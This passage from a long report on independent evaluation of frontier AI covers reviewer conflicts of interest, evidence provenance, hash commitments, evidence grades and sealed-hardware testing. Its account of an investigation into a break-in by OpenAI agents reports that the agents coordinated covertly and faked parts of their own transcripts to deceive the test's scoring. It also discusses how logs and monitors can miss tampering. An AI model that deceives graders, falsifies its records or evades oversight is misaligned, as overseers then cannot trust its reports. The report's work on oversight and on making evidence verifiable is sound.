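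The natural solution is to divide the work, as Anthropic did when it had SecureBio look at weapons and METR look at automated research. This works well for separate chapters of a report, but less well for questions that no chapter covers, such as whether the company keeps its safety promises.

An AI model could also do some of the reviewing that people lack time for. For the August report, Anthropic gave an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes. It disclosed the conflict of interest at the start ("I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models") and criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident that the company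 could have outlined. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

That is more candid than many human reviews. But Anthropic trained the model, wrote its instructions and decided whether to publish the review, so readers should treat it as an unusually good internal review.

### Where conflicts come from

The developer usually appoints its own reviewer and can pick one that has been lenient before. The remedy is to let someone else choose, such as a board committee or a government body. Whoever chooses still needs to know the field and will find only a few plausible candidates. Concentrating the choice is also risky. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of entities shouldn't control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

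Payment is the most familiar conflict of interest, and the dispute over FrontierMath shows that it can cause trouble even among well-meaning people. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI built to test AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on it, far more than any earlier model. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, the public learned that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding, and that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

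Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until about the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody showed that it had. Still, readers had assumed the score came from an independent test, when OpenAI had paid for the test and held most of the answers.

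Epoch later disclosed what OpenAI owned and could see. It also withheld from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems, so that it could check the company's scores on them, and promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and access. Withholding solutions was the more valuable change because it lets someone resolve the doubts that disclosure raises, although OpenAI had still seen most of the test.

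Some reviewers avoid developers' money by using outside funding. METR, for example, says it takes none from AI companies or their executives. But there isn't much other money. A proposal on Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and suggests that frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, started by the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. A reviewer that upset one company would then not lose all its income. However, the Forum belongs to the developers, who may all prefer lenient reviewers, so the fund would need trustees the developers couldn't remove. Government funding would avoid dependence on developers, but a government that badly wants its own country's companies to win the AI race might also prefer lenient reviewers.

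A reviewer's other business with the developer can create a bigger conflict of interest than the fee for the review. A firm that earns far more from selling a developer's products than from examining them has an obvious incentive to be lenient. Disclosure is the weakest control, and it works when readers can tell what to discount. Mother Jones, for example, told readers of its critical article about OpenAI's assessors that its parent company was suing OpenAI. A stronger control is to forbid reviewers from doing other business with the developer. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies whose accounts they audit. An equally strict rule for AI would leave few large firms eligible, because most of them use or sell the developers' models.

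Reviewers can also end up reviewing their own work. Apollo Research says its pilot builds on earlier joint projects with OpenAI, including one that stress-tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer didn't intend). That history is a large part of why Apollo is qualified, but it also means Apollo would sometimes have to criticise methods it helped test. Recusing anyone who worked on a method from judging it would help, but in a team of six, one recusal removes a sixth of the staff and possibly the only person who understands the method.

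Staff also move between developers and the organizations that review them. A reviewer who hopes to work for a developer next year may not want to annoy it, and one who has just left may be judging former colleagues they like or dislike. A cooling-off period requires people to wait between working for one side and joining or reviewing the other. Sarbanes-Oxley sets a one-year period for some jobs, so an accounting firm can't audit a company whose finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. Long waits make it harder to find qualified AI reviewers, because few people have the skills and their knowledge goes out of date within months. Waiting also doesn't remove friendships, shared investors or a general wish to be liked by people at the leading companies. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others doubt METR's independence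 because it has links to people who work at Anthropic or invest in it, a concern that refusing company money doesn't address.

A reviewer who wants to come back needs the developer's goodwill. Transluce and METR both expect to do a second assessment at OpenAI, so they will write up their first findings while their next access depends partly on OpenAI. The best control is for the developer to commit to the later review, with its scope in writing, before the first one starts. Reviewers can also publish every refusal, which makes it harder for the developer to punish them. Neither measure forces a developer to invite anyone back once the contract ends.

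### AEF-1 and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a consortium of organisations that do this kind of review, published a standard to set out some of these controls, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1). It covers how evaluations operate, so a good reviewer working under bad conditions could fail to meet it.

Its requirement 5.4 says that evaluators must publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is one example. When Transluce finds a security hole in a public system, it generally tells the developer first and then the public within 60 days, unless the two agree to wait while the developer makes an honest effort to fix it. For behavioural flaws such as deception or flattery, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. A developer with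 a pattern of retaliating against evaluators may get none, which gives the reviewer a little leverage to resist pressure to stay on good terms.

However, a reviewer can have a policy that meets this requirement and still be unable to apply it to confidential work, where readers most need it. Transluce's policy makes an exception for binding agreements, including non-disclosure agreements, under which Transluce commits only to a good-faith attempt to follow the spirit of the policy.

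AEF-1 also gives reviewers a common way to report the conditions they worked under. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI. SecureBio also follows it and adds its own practices, such as keeping a set of test tasks private. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. That is true if they mean standards written specifically for embedded work, but Transluce evidently thinks AEF-1 can already describe much of that work.

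In the open letter of 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" and set three minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation. The organisation "should not have other significant commercial business with them". It should also accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

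The condition on rewards covers invitations to return, so a developer breaks it by inviting back only reviewers who were lenient. Such a breach is almost impossible to prove because no one would write that term into a contract. The condition on other business is much easier to check, although someone has to decide how much business is "significant". None of the three conditions restricts who picks the reviewer, and they allow the developer to pay the reviewer directly as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings. By its own account of its funding, METR meets all three. The conditions don't cover the complaint about its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

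### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

The letter appeared the same day Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the work will include red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. It also says that embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees and verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments. OpenAI's pilots do not include this role.

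Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity, or roughly $200 million a year. No small nonprofit could match that, so the choice makes sense if staff is the scarcest qualification.

However, Faculty has a clear conflict of interest, because an alarming finding about Claude could hurt the sales of its parent company, Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it was forming a joint business group with Accenture to help large organisations adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

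Accenture meets the letter's condition on ownership, since Anthropic doesn't own it. It clearly fails the condition on other business, because a joint business group and 30,000 trained staff are significant. Anthropic pays for the work directly, which meets the condition on payment if the contract sets the same fee whatever Faculty finds.

Anthropic said it would fund Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", neither of which exists yet. This is a fair defence of a temporary arrangement, and Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering the weakness. The defence would be stronger if Anthropic set a date by which the arrangement must end.

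The answer doesn't address the joint business. Anthropic's announcement presents Accenture's commercial experience as a qualification, because the firm knows how companies use AI in practice and will bring that knowledge to its evaluations. This is true but somewhat irrelevant, since Accenture could have that experience without the partnership. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasted the partnership with the letter's condition and printed no reply on that point from Anthropic, Accenture or Faculty.

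Anthropic would find it awkward to fire Faculty, because Faculty's parent, Accenture, is such a big customer, whereas it could drop a tiny nonprofit without losing any revenue. This might protect Faculty, but only if Accenture wants it to be critical, and Accenture earns money when its clients trust Claude. Accenture could reduce the problem by keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from the joint business group and making sure nobody's bonus depends on sales of Claude, though both groups would still answer to the same chief executive.

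Having a reviewer without the conflict examine the same questions is better. Anthropic has since given METR staff access close to an employee's, and METR uses its own money. Where Faculty and METR agree, readers can mostly stop worrying about the joint business. It matters most for questions that only Faculty examines.

### Conflict terms in OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's pilots look better than the Accenture appointment on payment. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR does not take company money either. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for the assessors, but Transluce's summary of its terms doesn't mention a cooling-off period. A cooling-off rule is useful to readers only if they know how long it lasts, which jobs it covers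 and whether it applies in both directions.

The terms on staff are more worrying. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It is reasonable for OpenAI to check security, but it shouldn't decide which reviewers have conflicts, because it has an interest in the outcome. For example, it might see a conflict of interest in a researcher who has publicly criticised the company, while others might consider that researcher ideal. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declined. It would help if Transluce also reported how many employees OpenAI rejected and the reason for each rejection, without naming them.

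Disputes over access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also raise concerns directly with the committee, which will receive Transluce's complete findings. This is a real check on the managers, but a weaker one than an outside arbiter, because the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure.

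According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The blog takes the refusal as a sign of good motives, which is plausible. Goodfire meets the letter's ownership condition because OpenAI doesn't own it, but OpenAI may again want to buy the company that assesses it. The risk is tolerable mainly because Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and nobody should cite that work as independent assurance.

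### Who can demand a review

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to have a review. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent outside auditors but is voluntary. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its pilots as support for that commitment. Regulators and courts can compel a company to hand over evidence, and both the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI developers and California's lawsuit against OpenAI may eventually produce some. But regulators and courts usually act after something has gone wrong, and in a lawsuit the court decides who broke the law, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe.

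Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, is the closest example of a body that can demand a review in advance. It can require an external review of Anthropic's risk reports even if the managers don't want one. This addresses the problem of who appoints the reviewer better than anything in OpenAI's pilots, provided that the Trust also picks the reviewer and sets the review's scope.

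The Trust has a strong reason to use the power it left unused in August. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in that month's report that finding the gap in its filters had made it think other undiscovered problems of this kind were more likely. SecureBio's review covers only the weapons chapter. The Trust could ask for a search for similar failures, which would have to cover every platform through which people use Anthropic's models.

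## How can a reviewer tell that evidence is authentic and complete?

Bad evidence can mislead even an honest reviewer who has every permission and no conflict of interest. Suppose the biologist in the virus example receives a folder with the model's answers to the 200 questions. Someone may have edited the answers. Or the answers may be genuine but come from the wrong system, such as an older model, or the right model with its safeguards on when the claim is about the model without them. Or the answers may all be genuine and come from the right system, but the developer may have left out the worst attempts.

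Each problem needs its own check, because a folder that passes one can still fail the others. Forgery is probably the rarest problem, since faking 200 convincing transcripts takes work and amounts to fraud, while leaving some out is easy and can happen by accident.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an accident in SWE-agent, a widely used harness. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, carries out its tool calls (running a command, for example) and records what happened. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the program rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, the records of 19 out of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Nothing in those records was false, but a reader could not tell that anything was missing.

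### What a provenance record should hold

A provenance record documents where a piece of evidence came from, who produced it, who has held it and whether it has changed. For the virus test, the record might look like this.

| Entry | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The March checkpoint, with its identifier | The developer tests one model and releases another |
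| Prompts and tools | The full instructions, and whether the model could search the web | A weak prompt makes the model look ignorant |
| Safeguards | Helpful-only model, filters off | A refusal looks like inability |
| Run times | Start and end of every run | Nobody notices that the test came before a further round of training |
| All attempts | 212 runs, of which 12 crashed | The developer keeps the attempts it likes |
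| Grader | Two virologists, with their marking guide | A lenient grader marks useful answers as failures |
| Exclusions | The 12 crashed runs, with the error messages | Dropped runs look like runs that never happened |
| Custody | Test team to risk team on 3 April, risk team to reviewer on 20 April | Nobody knows who had a chance to edit the files |

A complete record includes crashed runs, because a run can crash just after the model has given a dangerously good answer. It also includes repeat runs. Otherwise, a developer could run the whole test five times, report only the lowest score, and show the reviewer a genuine set of 200 answers.

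Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose that every record used to support a conclusion should state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was excluded and why. They describe a company that took readings from 3,413 public addresses online and had to exclude 82 because the readings might have been partial. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped at exactly the instrument's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A file cut off at the limit can carry a valid signature even though the rest of the content is missing. Under their rule, a record without a declared scope can't support a conclusion about anything beyond what was observed.

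The custody entry matters because anyone who holds the files can change them. Extra copies help if they reach the reviewer by different routes. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) points out that a tamperer has to alter every copy of the incriminating evidence that reaches the person checking it. A biologist who gets the answers from the test team and the server logs from the infrastructure team is harder to fool than one who gets both from the test team.

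### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

The developer normally writes the provenance record itself, and could write it after the fact to suit its story. Some fairly simple cryptography lets it fix the evidence at a certain date, without publishing it, so that nobody can quietly change it later. For a single transcript the procedure goes like this:

1. The developer adds a long random number to the transcript. Without it, somebody who suspected that the whole transcript was "I can't help with that" could test the guess in step 2.
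2. It runs the result through a hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If *m* is the transcript, *r* the random number and H the hash function, the developer now has *c* = H(*r*, *m*).
3. It signs *c*. A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, with which anyone can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed exactly this *c*.
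4. It gets a date from someone else, either by publishing *c* or by sending it to a timestamping service, which signs *c* together with the time.
5. Months later, it gives the reviewer *r* and *m*. The reviewer computes the hash and compares it with the published one.

The published *c* is a commitment, which reveals nothing about the transcript to the public but lets the reviewer notice if the developer swaps in another one. But the publication date shows only that the transcript existed by then. The developer could have run the test a year earlier or made up the transcript that morning.

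Anthropic uses commitments for security weaknesses that its models find in other people's software. When it announced its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic published hashes of its write-ups of many unfixed weaknesses and promised to reveal each write-up after a fix. It also keeps a public ledger of such commitments. Outsiders can't tell what was hashed until Anthropic reveals the write-up, but anyone can then check that Anthropic had it when it claimed to.

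For a long log, the developer can chain the hashes, so that each one covers both a new entry and the previous hash. Changing entry 5 then changes every hash from entry 5 onward. If an outside party holds the signed final hash, the reviewer can detect any later change, deletion, insertion, reordering or truncation. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which tests such a scheme for robots, adds that the scheme doesn't guarantee that every event was logged.

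*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a similar limit for a machine that an attacker takes over. Outside copies of the hashes protect entries written before the takeover, but no scheme of this kind can guarantee that later entries are true. That is a bigger problem for confidential evaluations than for hacked servers, because a developer testing its own model controls the machine from the first entry.

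### A commitment to 200 transcripts

Suppose that on 1 April the developer publishes 200 numbered hashes, one for each transcript. In June it shows the reviewer 180 transcripts with their random numbers, and all 180 match their hashes. The reviewer now knows that nobody has changed those 180 since 1 April, and which 20 committed files it hasn't seen. If the developer hands those over later, it can't substitute milder ones.

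The commitment doesn't reveal what the missing 20 transcripts contain or why they are missing, but the reviewer can still calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose the model gave seriously useful help in 9 of the 180 available transcripts, or 5%. If it gave none in the missing 20, the true figure is 9 out of 200, or 4.5%. If it helped in all of them, the figure is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. The reviewer can therefore report a range of 4.5% to 14.5%. Reporting 5% would assume that the missing transcripts resemble the rest, and a developer that wanted to hide something would withhold transcripts that differ from the rest.

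It matters a lot who chose the 20 transcripts to leave out. If 5 of the 200 contain dangerous help, leaving out 20 at random would remove all five about once in 160,000 tries, but a developer that had read the transcripts could remove all five every time. So a reviewer with time for only part of the evidence should choose that part at random, after the developer has committed.

The form of the commitment also affects what the reviewer can verify. If the developer had published a single hash of all 200 transcripts joined together, the reviewer couldn't verify any of the 180, because computing that hash requires the complete set. A Merkle tree solves this problem. The developer hashes each transcript, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. After publishing the root, the developer can prove that any transcript belongs to the set by supplying about eight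 other hashes. But if the developer never published the total number of transcripts, the reviewer could verify all 180 without learning that there were 200. *Notarized Agents* (2026) makes the same point about logs of AI agents' actions, where the guarantee covers the receipts that the log's operator returns but not those it withholds.

Even the best version can't show that there were only 200 transcripts. The developer might have done 300 runs, deleted the worst 100 transcripts on 31 March and committed to the rest. To rule that out, the developer would have to publish the planned number of runs before the test, or let an outsider record the runs as they happen.

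### Sealed records that are false

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain reveals tampering by the program that writes the record. They added one to a harness called aider and made aider falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain check. The researchers also audited sixteen such harnesses and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

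Even careful readers can miss altered evidence. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and gave the originals and the altered copies to three AI models and a panel of people. By majority vote, the people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the untouched ones, so its warnings were weak evidence of alteration. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could no longer pick them out even with the original alongside, so readers would probably do better at detecting cruder alterations.

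A second record, kept by someone else, worked much better. The researchers logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, outside the harness, and compared this log with the harness's own record. They counted anything missing from the harness's record as an omission and anything found only there as a fabrication. On one set of runs, with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records.

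A reviewer of confidential evidence can borrow this method but would want to run the outside log. The researchers ran that log themselves, and on those runs they could also compare it with the copies that the model's provider had stored. When a developer evaluates its own model, it runs the harness, the log and the model. Comparing two records from the same company can still reveal an honest mistake, which is unlikely to appear in both, but it is weak protection against a company determined to deceive.

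### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the strongest adversary whose tampering it would expose. They designed the scale for AI agents that do office work such as checking invoices, but it is easy to apply to evaluations. Each grade also has all the gaps of the grades below it in the table.

| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that can stay undetected |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The AI agent's own account of what it did | Edits by the agent itself |
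| E1 | Logs that the provider controls | Edits by the operator or host, and rewriting by the provider |
| E2 | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses | Fabrication by the provider before the record enters the log |
| E3 | Records made under remote attestation (a signed statement from secure hardware about which software it is running) or a comparable proof | A compromise of the hardware or witnesses on which the scheme relies |

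In an office, the operator, the host and the provider may be three different companies, but when a developer tests its own model, they are usually the same company, whose claim the reviewer is checking. Ordinary transcripts from a developer are therefore E1. They offer some protection against a model that misreports what it did, but none against a developer that edits the file. Deeper access doesn't change this, because a reviewer with the model's weights and a thousand internal documents may still be reading files that the company could have altered. Signing the transcripts and committing them to a witnessed log would raise them to E2, though a developer could still invent a transcript before signing it.

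The overall evidence grade is the grade of the weakest record the conclusion depends on. If the biologist's conclusion depends on 200 signed, witnessed transcripts and one ordinary spreadsheet listing which runs to exclude, the grade is E1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander support this with a model of an auditor who is appointed by a regulator, uses entirely different AI tools from the company under audit, and reads only logs the provider controls. The modelled auditor catches 85.9% of one kind of fault that leaves a trace in such logs and 100% of another, but none of two other kinds, one of which is an operator rewriting the log. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the model's parameters rather than measuring them, so the percentages deserve little weight. The zeros come from the assumption that an independent auditor can't see what somebody has already removed, which is hard to dispute for the rewritten log.

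The grades don't measure completeness. A developer could earn E3 for 180 transcripts and never mention the other 20, so Ghanem and Al-Bander report the scope of the evidence separately.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in and had to work out quickly whether their evidence was genuine and complete. They describe how they did this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's agents had found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test, so the main evidence was a copy of their message board and the transcripts of individual agents, including their written reasoning.

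OpenAI had planned a two-day visit ending on 31 July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board, which had some 1.2 million entries and arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how OpenAI had assembled the data or what it had left out.

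On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but said they could proceed with what they had if they described the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed because collecting everything would take much longer, and invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up their questions. During that visit they learned that OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show what attackers did, but they are a poor guide to how typical those attackers were.

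The investigators then found a way to measure how much was missing. If the transcripts were complete, they would show an agent writing each message on the board. The investigators drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the roughly 285 transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. On 12 August it sent the investigators this result and invited them back again.

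The third visit, on 15 and 16 August, produced a nearly complete set of transcripts. OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then sampled another 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind six more, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That claim is slightly too strong for a sample of 100, because 99 successes are compatible with a true figure of about 95%, but 99 out of 100 is a much better result than the earlier three out of fifteen.

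The extra transcripts changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts. A report published after the second visit would have missed this, even with its gaps disclosed.

Like the outside log of Dai and colleagues, the message test worked because it compared two records of the same events. OpenAI supplied both records, but to hide an agent completely it would have had to remove the agent's transcript, its messages and other agents' replies to them. The test could still miss an agent that joined the attack without using the main board, because OpenAI had picked the final transcripts by their contact with that board and the sampled messages came from it. The investigators did find agents communicating elsewhere, though apparently not much.

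It was harder to establish whether the transcripts were genuine. OpenAI attested that it hadn't redacted them, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. But at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained output that an agent had faked, apparently to learn how to deceive the test's scoring system. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Logs controlled by the provider are supposed to be safe from tampering by the agent, but parts of these were not. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the agents also had enough control of the system that they might have been able to edit the board, though the investigators thought a material change unlikely.

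The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see the clock. They checked their estimates against exact times from OpenAI for 20 actions and found them accurate to within a few minutes. But about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, and the investigators had to rely on OpenAI's word for what that model was and whether OpenAI meant to release it. OpenAI also redacted some of the context on how it had trained the model.

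The investigators had nearly all the evidence but could not read all of it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The AI agents that did most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which could make deception look more innocent than it was. The investigators had no time to read much of the output from several of their searches.

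Worse, GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that an auditor that shares technology with the system it audits tends to miss the same things. Using another company's model would have reduced that risk, although OpenAI might well have refused to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

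Mother Jones wrote that the result was "not exactly a complete study". That is a fair description of the reading of the data, but the data itself was by the end close to complete for the period and questions in scope. According to The Decoder, METR had said earlier that a full investigation of an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

The published report contains less than the investigators saw. They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these to be published verbatim, and the published report marks paraphrases of others with curly brackets. In a statement on the first page, three named people vouch that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, but readers can't verify this.

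The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They write in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with developers, and that they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. This pressure is much more likely to have affected the wording, or the placement of awkward findings, than the count of 93 messages out of 100.

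## Can secure hardware or cryptography replace trust in a reviewer?

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to rely on OpenAI to tell them which model most of the agents ran on, and readers have to trust the investigators about nearly everything else. Secure hardware and cryptography can let anyone check some of these claims. They work well for narrow facts, such as which model was tested and what it scored, but somebody still has to judge whether the test was any good.

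Each side of a review has something it doesn't want to share with the other. Suppose the biologist in the virus example writes 200 new questions. The biologist won't give them to the developer, which could train its next model on them, and the developer won't share the model's weights, because it can't recall a copy that leaks. If the biologist tests the model over the internet instead, the questions still pass through the developer's servers, and the biologist can't tell which model is answering.

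### A test inside a sealed computer

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware walls off from everything else on the machine. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what happens there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run AI evaluations in one. It works roughly like this:

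1. The reviewer and a regulator agree on the test. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates a pair of keys: a public one for encrypting and a private one that never leaves the enclave.
2. The secure chip measures the software, which means that it computes hashes of what the enclave loaded. It signs those hashes together with the enclave's public key. This signed statement is the remote attestation.
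3. The developer and the reviewer each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the published software. If everything matches, they are dealing with a real enclave running the program they inspected.
4. The developer encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the reviewer encrypts the questions and the marking code. Neither can read the other's upload.
5. The enclave decrypts both, hashes them and runs the test in a sandbox, a further compartment that stops the model or the marking code from tampering with the rest.
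6. Only one agreed result leaves, such as the score. The chip signs it together with the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes the signed statement in a public log.

A customer can later query the model in another enclave, which runs only if the weights match the hash in the log.

The 2025 prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. They had to compress the weights to 4 bits each and run the model without a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. It wrote 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU price. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the enclave itself.)

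That overhead is manageable for a small test. If the model wrote 500 tokens in answer to each of the biologist's 200 questions, the test would take about 15 hours and cost less than six dollars. The main obstacle is model size, because the largest models need many GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues noted that GPUs with enclave support, such as Nvidia's H100, couldn't yet share one enclave. For models that fit on a suitable GPU, they expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times.

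Compression also changes the result. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge test and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although the two set-ups also allowed different lengths of text. The enclave can compress the model itself and attest that the small model came from the large one, but that doesn't show they are equally capable. If the claim is that a model can't help anyone make a virus, testing a less capable compressed version makes the full model look safer than it is.

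A signed score alone also omits other information, such as how many answers the marking code couldn't parse. Leaving those answers out raises the 51.4% score to 57.4%, so they must have been about one in ten. It would be better to send the reviewer the transcripts as well, encrypted so that the developer can't read them. The enclave's public software would have to send them, because secret marking code could leak the weights in the same file.

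The compressed model also scored differently in two runs outside the enclave (48.6% and 52.6%), because it chooses its words partly at random. So here too, the two sides have to agree on the number of runs beforehand.

### Secret criteria, public commitments

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies remote attestation to the AI-assisted scoring of grant applications. The funding agency wants to keep its model and marking scheme secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them, but a rejected applicant wants to know that the agency used the model and scheme it had approved.

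In this design, the agency first publishes a signed list of hashes of the approved model, marking scheme, prompt and software. For each application, the enclave then produces an "attested evaluation bundle" containing a hash of the original file, a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read, the measurement of the model and marking scheme, the time and the output. The enclave signs the bundle with a key that exists only inside the enclave. An appeal board can check the bundle against the published list without seeing the marking scheme.

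Bicakci gives no measurements, so the paper is evidence that the idea is coherent, but not that it works at scale. AI evaluations could still use the published list. If a developer had to identify the model and the test by their hashes in advance, it couldn't decide afterwards which ones counted. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency keeps its own list, and would prefer an independent body to keep it. Developers would have the same conflict if they kept their own lists, so an independent body would be preferable there too.

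The design does not protect documents before they reach the enclave. Software first strips hidden text out of each application, and if that step garbled an application, the enclave would still sign the resulting score. Recording hashes of the file before and after stripping lets an auditor who can get the original file repeat the step and catch the mistake.

### Compromised hardware

Remote attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the company that made the chip. If attackers extract a chip's signing key, they can sign a score for a test that never ran. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclave hardware. One reads secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory, another uses malicious interrupts, and a third, BadRAM, gives the processor false information about where its memory is. People can stop trusting an enclave version once researchers break it, but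 every result it signed before then also becomes doubtful.

Physical access is a bigger worry in AI evaluation than in ordinary cloud computing. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's declared protection for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. A bank that rents the chip can probably accept that risk, since the cloud company has little reason to attack its own customers. A developer that tests its model in its own building has the chip, the engineers and a strong interest in the score. A neutral data centre would be safer for the public, though the developer may not want its weights there.

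The two sides could also run the test on chips from several makers. Forging the result would then require breaking every maker's chip, but the weights and the questions would be less safe, because breaking any one chip would be enough to steal them.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here the statement is that the model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain answer to a certain question. Proving such statements is called provable inference, and it works in five steps:

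1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, which is a commitment like those for transcripts.
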